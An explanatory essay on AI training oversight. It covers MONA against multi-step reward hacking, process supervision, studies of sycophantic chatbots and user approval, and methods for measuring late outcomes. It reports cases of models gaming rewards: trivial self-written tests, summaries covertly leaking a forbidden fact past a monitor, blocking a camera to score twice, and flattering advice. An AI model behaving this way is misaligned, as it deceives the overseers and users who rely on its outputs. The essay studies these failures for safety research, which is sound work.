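A model trained on simulated results learns whatever produces good ones, which can include tricks its developers never noticed. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to avoid this. The training is myopic because it treats each step of a task separately. The overseer looks ahead, scoring each step by how useful they expect it to be, and later results can't change that score.

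### What each method maximises

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the present reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is again the discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

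$r^I$ is the immediate reward, such as whether a program runs, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task.

Suppose the small firm's assistant first designs a monthly report on suppliers and then picks a supplier. The owner scores the report by how useful it looks, and later scores the supplier by what the report shows.

| Report | Score for the report | Later score for the supplier | Total |
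|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Leaves out late deliveries | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Without discounting, ordinary training favours the incomplete report because its total is higher. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7, so it favours the complete one. The owner only has to find the complete report a little more useful, and doesn't have to realise that the assistant could profit from the omission.

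Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps and no single step would be enough alone. MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. If the assistant adds a note saying that late deliveries would just clutter the report, and the owner believes it and gives the report 0.9, training with MONA will favour the incomplete report with the note.

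The same distinction appears in the paper's theorem as a difference in control incentives. At each step, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick for later, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer now.

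The theorem covers what training rewards but doesn't determine what a trained model will do. A step that looks good to the overseer might happen to be the first half of a trick. A model could also pick up long-term goals of its own and take a step that commits it to pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues trace this second worry largely to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), and they offer no guarantee against either problem.

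### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the paper's main coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the code's score affected how the model learned to write tests.

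After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, while the MONA agents scored higher on good tests the researchers had kept back. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but MONA gave them no reward for writing easy tests that wrong code could pass.

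The agents could also have cheated in one step, by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA wouldn't have prevented this, but the length penalty of 0.002 points per character did. Ten such lines of 40 characters each would lose the agent 0.8 points, when passing every test earns only 1.

The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed a fact it wasn't supposed to use, and a monitor failed to notice.

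The third experiment used a grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score once, but it can score twice if it first blocks the camera with one box. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent maximised reward, it became more likely to block the camera.

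When the approval was less accurate, agents with short horizons failed more often, and a somewhat longer horizon helped them finish the task without tampering. But the longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the trick takes. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons stayed safe. A developer who doesn't know the trick would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

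Agents that always blocked the camera at the start of MONA training unlearned the habit, so the method doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce such tricks. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. During ordinary training, the agents tried various ways to coordinate, including hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but they settled into normal bidding, as they also did with MONA. The researchers blame the training setup and call the result inconclusive.

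### Approval that comes from a simulated result

The loan task also provided the clearest evidence on whether an overseer can use simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still maximised only the score for its current step. Because the copy was frozen, the agent couldn't develop a private code with it.

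The hacking came back anyway. The agent learned which tone would lead the frozen copy to the high-scoring answer, and so passed on the fact it wasn't supposed to use. Restricting training to one step doesn't help if that step's score already includes the rest of the task. The approval has to depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

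| Basis for the approval | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Steps whose value only the forecaster can see, including tricks |
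| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Steps that nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation |
| Someone observes the real result | Any trick that ordinary training would teach |

The prediction market example shows that accurate forecasts aren't enough. Traders might notice that the incomplete supplier report will lead to higher scores, and correctly bet on it. If the owner then approved the report because of its market price, the assistant would learn to submit incomplete reports even though nobody had observed a result.

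The rule against using results has exceptions. When readers of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested letting the overseer see what happens immediately after each action. The overseer could then judge a click by looking at the page it opened. This seems sensible, because a click on the wrong link is easy to recognise and rarely gives the agent much chance to mislead anyone.

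### Foresight or hindsight

Liang and colleagues' method, which shows raters a simulated result before they rate, therefore conflicts directly with MONA. Each method addresses a problem the other does not.

Liang and colleagues want to stop an assistant from benefiting from raising false hopes. MONA doesn't stop this, and its designers say it can't prevent a chatbot from choosing answers that match the user's beliefs. RLHF on single answers already resembles MONA, since it rewards each answer for immediate approval and ignores what follows. The misleading shop adviser was trained on such ratings.

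Hindsight works well in the shop because the adviser can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. But in the loan task, the measured result rewarded what the designers had forbidden. Similarly, if the simulation used the assistant's own report to show the owner how the new supplier was doing, hindsight ratings would reward the assistant for leaving out late deliveries.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI can more easily distort the overseer's forecast or the measure of the result. For very capable future systems, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on the forecast. They argue, on what they call pragmatic grounds, that a single step gives an agent less room to deceive, and that other methods, such as giving overseers expert or AI help, can catch one-step tricks. The shoppers at first rated the misleading adviser favourably, which is a reason to doubt this argument for ordinary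 users. However, an overseer with the product list would have spotted the false claims at once.

The experiments don't show which method is better. In Liang and colleagues' tasks, an adviser had little chance to prepare a trick over several steps, and the judges in Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tasks didn't have to predict how a real person would fare. The frozen copy in the loan task is close to a hindsight simulation, but it made decisions and didn't rate advice based on how that advice turned out.

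A developer could use forecasts for training and keep results for testing. The owner would score the assistant's reports as they appeared, and after a year an outside accountant would compare the firm's savings with those of firms using a different assistant. The assistant couldn't learn during training to distort the accountant's figures, because training wouldn't use them. This protection would weaken if the developer trained many assistants and kept the one with the best figures, because that would also favour an assistant that happened to distort them.

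### The cost of doing only what the overseer understands

An agent trained with MONA usually earns less reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it isn't trained to maximise total reward. Whether the agent is actually worse depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the future reward that policy would earn. If the approval equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after the present step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect training.

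An agent trained on its overseer's forecasts can therefore surpass the overseer. But like an approval-directed agent, it probably wouldn't learn a step whose value the overseer can't see, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

One reader of the blog post asked whether such training would produce an agent that impresses its judges but can't get anything done. Shah thought a weak agent would be inefficient rather than ineffective. For example, if the user wants to book a table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the next approved step should be to go back. This is reassuring about careless mistakes, but less so about an agent that can find arguments that fool the overseer every time.

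Another reader asked why the overseer, if it is an AI, shouldn't choose the actions itself. The authors replied that the agents in both language-model tasks had improved during training, which suggests that they gained something from the overseer's judgments. The coding task is weak evidence for this, as the authors partly acknowledge, because they had told the agent, but not its judge, to program badly. The agent may just have recovered abilities that the judge already had.

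In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied what happens when the approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect one. Heath first checked the original comparison using Farquhar and colleagues' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Most of this evidence came from the original runs, so it confirms the reported figures but isn't an independent replication.

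Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best of these agents never tampered, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and failed in the rest. The absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the tampering back.

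In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems that existed then and recommended trying better monitoring first. But they warned that ordinary training can teach a model to evade a monitor if the monitor's verdicts affect its reward. They would consider MONA earlier where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

A company might struggle to justify using MONA, because it would see the lower training score but not the tricks that MONA had prevented. It could look for evidence of their effect by comparing how often code from MONA-trained and ordinary agents causes bugs months later. An ordinary agent that had learned to skip error checks to make its code faster might score higher in training but cause more bugs later.

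### Grading the steps or the answer

Before MONA, researchers were already comparing judging steps with judging results, mostly in mathematics. Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives the usual argument for process supervision, that it shows where a mistake occurred and can correct a model that reasons badly but still reaches the right answer.

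In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having it imitate human-written solutions. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a correct answer came with at least one faulty step.

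| Training | How the model chose among its solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scores from a reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scores from a reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers left far more faulty reasoning behind correct ones, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the difference. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the people checking them often disagreed. For example, counting only errors that both checkers found would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting every error that either found would raise it to 22.8%.

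The reward models in the last two rows were trained only on whether final answers were correct, but their scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of individual steps than with the correctness of the answers. Training on these scores instead of directly on correct answers reduced faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human judgments of steps. Feedback on results can teach a model something about good reasoning, at least in simple arithmetic, where a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer.

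One version of the experiment was similar to MONA, which came later. It treated each step as a separate task, generated 96 candidates, and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human judgments of steps. The final model gave wrong answers to 12.9% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the best version that scored whole solutions, so short-sighted training barely raised the error rate here. But the people judging the steps had a correct solution to consult, which the owner of a firm never has. The reward model had also already learned from final answers, which MONA would rule out.

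*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. Reward models chose the best of 500 solutions to each problem. Those trained on judgments of individual steps chose correct answers more often than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data tested. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics.

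Process supervision differs from MONA because a model that receives feedback on every step can still learn to take a low-scoring step to get higher scores later. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a training method that credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If three steps score −0.5, 1 and 1, the first gets a credit of 1.5, and training reinforces it despite its low score. MONA would give it a credit of −0.5. In the coding experiment, the agent that wrote trivial tests had also received feedback on each step.

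Many step scores also come from results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that avoids the expense of having people grade every step. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer indicates how good the step is. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might score 0.75. Such scores don't count as approval under MONA because they reward whatever leads to the measured result, as the frozen copy did in the loan task.

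This matters less in mathematics, where the measured result is usually the one people want and a program can easily check it. Sometimes a program can check the steps too. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares different mixtures of rewards for correct steps and for the final answer in training a small model. A solution with three of four steps right and a wrong answer earns 0.675 if steps make up 90% of the reward, and 0.075 if they make up 10%. For advice about suppliers, a program can check the arithmetic, but somebody still has to either forecast whether the supplier will deliver or wait to find out.

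## What users approve of at the time and what they report later

Researchers who study real users can ask them what they think of advice on the day and ask again weeks later how things went, instead of simulating the outcome. Few studies do exactly this. Some record approval on the day and measure something else later, such as well-being, while others collect a fresh rating after each conversation. If the small firm's owner gives January's advice a 9 and February's a 6, the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the owner has changed their mind about January's advice.

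### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. It was run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group, about one in nine, talked to it about a hobby instead. Participants answered questions about their mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being before the conversation, straight after it and, for the 95% who came back, two to three weeks later.

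At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People who had said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to have done so.

There is less evidence that following the advice helped. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group, by 0.09. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Luettgau and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies.

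A company that counted followed advice as good advice would consider the 75.6% follow rate a success. But the trial gives no reason to think that following a chatbot's advice about a relationship improved people's well-being more than following its advice about a hobby. It also doesn't show that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how people would have felt without one, and a good career decision may take more than three weeks to improve someone's well-being.

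Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher than with impersonal advice. But people who got personalised advice were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

Participants didn't seem to follow advice less when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed even the advice that a grading model classed as high-stakes. But the trial contained very little bad advice. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one. The researchers had good ethical reasons for using it, but it kept them from observing what happens when people approve of harmful advice, which is where the two standards differ. The trial also covered only a single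 conversation per person and relied on participants' own accounts of whether they had followed the advice.

### Ratings over a month

People's first impressions of a chatbot may not last when they use it repeatedly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100.

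In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the two after a single conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

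Ratings of helpfulness were different. On average, people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this comparison didn't change detectably during the month. So early and later ratings can agree, and whether they do may depend on what people are asked to rate.

Agreement between ratings doesn't prove that either is a good guide to people's interests. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks of daily chatbot use. People's sadness about conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week, even though their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Companies should be wary of treating continued use as a sign of lasting approval, because people can want to keep using something they enjoy less than they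 did.

Each of these later ratings is also an immediate judgment of that day's conversation, and nobody rated the first conversation again. The study shows how approval changes as people get used to a chatbot, but not whether they came to regret anything it had told them.

### Advice about a quarrel

Sycophantic advice is a more direct test, because what pleases the user may damage the user's relationship with somebody else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first checked how common such advice is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

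The affirmation is often subtle. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asks whether it was wrong to spend two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's reply calls this "unconventional" and attributes it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches. Afterwards they rated the reply, how strongly they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of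 an affirming reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

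People preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. They also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the affirming adviser. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirming advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical advice. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

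However, the researchers took all these measurements on the same day. They didn't check whether anybody apologised or a friendship ended, so the harm is predicted from what people intended. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict at least gives an outside reason to think an apology was due. For the real ones, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

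The comparison also lacks a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from affirming replies discouraging an apology and how much from critical replies encouraging one. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often read them as affirming.

Critics have also asked which people an AI should resemble. In a July 2026 letter to Science about the study, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University described sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that any single group of people is an imperfect comparison, because users treat AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They also say their findings held when they replaced the forum's verdicts with those of paid online workers. Both groups were strangers, so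 it is unclear whether close friends would have sided with the user more or less often. This affects the claim that models affirm people too much, but not the experiments on the effects of affirmation.

### Three weeks of agreement

A later, longer study by some of the same researchers added a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody.

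People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, whereas the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots faded. A developer who collected ratings only at the last session would still have chosen the sycophantic version.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social life, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure only as an exploratory one. But later ratings of a chatbot are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Someone who finds an evening with friends slightly disappointing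 is unlikely to blame a chatbot conversation from earlier in the week, and even less likely to go back and give it a thumbs-down.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking people which chatbot they want to keep talking to is therefore different from asking which one advised them well.

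Asking users about helpfulness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Warmth didn't raise ratings of helpfulness in Kirk and colleagues' study, but sycophancy did in the three-week study. This may be because warmth changes only how a chatbot talks, while sycophancy changes what it concludes, and people tend to find a conclusion helpful when they already agree with it.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. In the Science paper, Cheng and colleagues had compared affirmation with criticism, so some of their effect may have come from the criticism. The two results are compatible, though, since people can become surer that they acted well without blaming anyone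 else.

### Regret depends on finding out

Records of ordinary use include people who are losing touch with reality, whom experiments with volunteers can't safely include. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations and summarise them in groups. They were looking for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that their family is spying on them, pronounce a partner "toxic", or write romantic messages that the user sends unchanged.

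Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

A few conversations showed that the harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because users who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

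They then took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compared the share of thumbs-up with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Far below average |
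| The user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | Far below average |

The first row fits the other studies, in which people liked advice that may not have served them. The next two rows are more informative because the harm had already occurred. People who had sent a message that felt false usually knew it, sometimes at once, and a typical remark was "It wasn't me." But most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy still believed in it, including some who had ended relationships or lost money as a result. They didn't recognise these consequences as bad, and they still approved of the assistant.

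Part of this contrast comes from the classification method itself. The model identified actions that went against users' values largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give low ratings. It also treated some grateful remarks, such as "you've opened my eyes", as signs of a false belief, and grateful people give high ratings. So we can't tell from the table how often people with false beliefs approve of the assistant that encouraged those beliefs, but it does show that users can still approve of an assistant after it has harmed them.

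Later approval depends on both how often an assistant harms its users and how often they find out. Suppose two assistants each advise 1,000 people. The first misleads 100 of them, of whom 10 find out. The second misleads 40, of whom 20 find out. If people regret only what they discover, the first assistant causes half as much regret as the second, although it misleads more than twice as many people. A developer who trained on later ratings would favour the first assistant, rewarding mistakes that are hard to discover.

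The simulated hindsight ratings in the shop experiment avoided this problem because the researchers told every customer whether the product had the required feature. Nobody gives that kind of information to a user who wrongly believes a colleague is plotting against them.

Sycophantic advice may even make users less likely to discover that it was bad. According to Stanford, participants in the Science study thought the affirming and critical chatbots equally objective, so they had little reason to suspect the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who then doesn't apologise may have fewer chances to hear it from that person. None of these studies followed a quarrel long enough to test this.

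Sharma and colleagues' comparison has other weaknesses. Users choose which conversations to rate, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for a useful answer that came before the harmful one. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. However, the results were similar across topics, so the high ratings don't simply come from users rating more generously when they talk about relationships.

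### From users' ratings to a preference model

Whether such ratings affect an assistant depends on how its developer uses them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, also called a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations, such as ones in which a user asks the assistant to settle a moral question, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a reply that took over the user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

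The researchers drew groups of different sizes from these replies and selected the reply in each group that the preference model scored highest. The preference model has more influence in larger groups because it has more replies to choose from. If it favoured replies that took over the user's judgment, their share of the selected replies would rise with group size. That share hardly changed. To show what strong pressure either way would do, the researchers compared these results with those of two artificial scorers, one that always chose such replies and one that always avoided them.

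This is more reassuring than the thumbs-up figures, since the preference model didn't favor these conversations, though users seemed to. But according to Shapira and colleagues' account of RLHF, training on its scores wouldn't reduce the problem either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers should explicitly include the effect on users' judgment in what the preference model scores.

The test is rough. The conversations were invented and deliberately difficult, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently, or changed its classification because a reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant with that classifier might get one that gives the same advice and adds the phrase.

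## Measuring consequences that come late or are never seen

A user who still believes a chatbot's false claim will approve of it no matter how late they are asked. Instead of relying on the user, a judge can measure consequences directly by checking a firm's accounts, a patient's health or the bugs in a program. But some consequences take years to appear, and if an output is rejected, nobody sees what would have happened had it been used.

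### Where to stop counting

Suppose an AI assistant recommends new invoicing software to a firm. Setup costs $3,000 in the first month, and the software saves $500 a month for two years. Then the vendor stops supporting it, and moving the firm's records elsewhere costs $12,000 in month 25. The baseline is keeping the old software, which would have continued to work as before.

| Horizon | Savings so far | Costs so far | Verdict on the advice |
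|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,500 worse |
| 12 months | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 better |
| 24 months | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 better |
| 25 months | $12,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 worse |

The verdict reverses twice, and each row is correct for its horizon. The 25-month total is the most complete, but a developer who has to decide in the spring whether to keep the assistant can't wait for it. A longer horizon also isn't always better, because after ten years so much else will have changed at the firm that nobody could tell what the software contributed.

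Before seeing any results, the judge can at least fix the period over which consequences will be counted. Otherwise the vendor and a critic will each choose the cutoff that favors their case, such as month 24 for the vendor and month 25 for the critic. The period should also be long enough to include costs that people already expect, such as those that begin when a support contract ends.

### Predicting late results from early ones

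Companies that test changes to their products face the same problem. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes how they deal with it and defines a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. The simplest way to estimate the long-run effect is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a more careful method, the surrogate index. It needs old records that contain both early measurements $S$ and the late outcome $Y$, along with background facts $X$ about each person. From these records, the analyst learns the average late outcome for each combination of early measurements and background:

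$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The analyst then runs an experiment, records only the early measurements, and uses $\mu$ to fill in the outcome that hasn't happened yet. If chance decides who gets the new product ($A=1$) and who doesn't ($A=0$), the estimated long-run effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid A=0\,]$$

Suppose a school tests an AI tutor in September, and the exam is in June. In past years, 80% of pupils who finished their September exercises passed the exam, and 50% of the others did. In the experiment, 70% of pupils with the tutor finish the exercises, compared with 40% of those without it. The index predicts that 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of pupils with the tutor will pass, and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of those without it. The tutor seems to add 9 percentage points to the pass rate.

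*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which students get the tutor and how well they do, and assigning the tutor at random ensures this. The tutor may affect exam results only through the exercises, a condition called surrogacy. The exercises must also predict exam results the same way now as in the old records.

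Surrogacy fails if the tutor gives away the answers, because pupils then finish more exercises but learn less from them. If only 60% of those who finish go on to pass, the true pass rate with the tutor is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%. The tutor has then lowered the pass rate by 5 points, though it seemed to raise it by 9. A short test in October, taken without the tutor, would probably have exposed the problem, which is why the index works better with many early measurements than with one.

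A good tutor can also look better than it is. Keen pupils tend both to finish their exercises and to pass, so in the old records some of the effect of keenness looks like an effect of the exercises. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such a hidden common cause leads to overestimates. It also describes the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement goes up while long-term retention goes down.

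The method has worked well in at least one commercial test. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the method's estimates with actual revenue from customers over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy designed to maximise revenue in the first few months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

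That success is less reassuring for developers who want to train a model on such an index. In the old records, pupils did their own exercises. Training would reward the model for anything that gets exercises finished, including giving pupils the answers, and this could break the link between early and late results that made the index accurate.

### Outputs that nobody tried

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also studied it using bail decisions. Lending has the same problem, because a bank sees defaults only among the people it lent to (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022).

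Filling in missing outcomes from similar cases is risky because a judge may notice something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. If judges release only the calmer defendants with a certain record, and most of them return to court, an algorithm that uses only the files will rate everyone with that record as safe to release.

Suppose an AI gives a group of firms 1,000 recommendations to switch suppliers. As before, a good switch saves $10,000 and a failed one costs $30,000. The firms accept 600 recommendations and reject 400.

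| Recommendations | Would work out | Would fail | Result of accepting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 accepted | 540 | 60 | Gain of $3.6 million, which the firms see |
| 400 rejected, if the firms were too cautious | 320 | 80 | Gain of $0.8 million, which nobody sees |
| 400 rejected, if the firms judged well | 200 | 200 | Loss of $4 million, which nobody sees |

The firms' records are the same whichever of the last two rows is true, so the firms can't tell from a 10% failure rate among accepted recommendations whether they should have accepted more.

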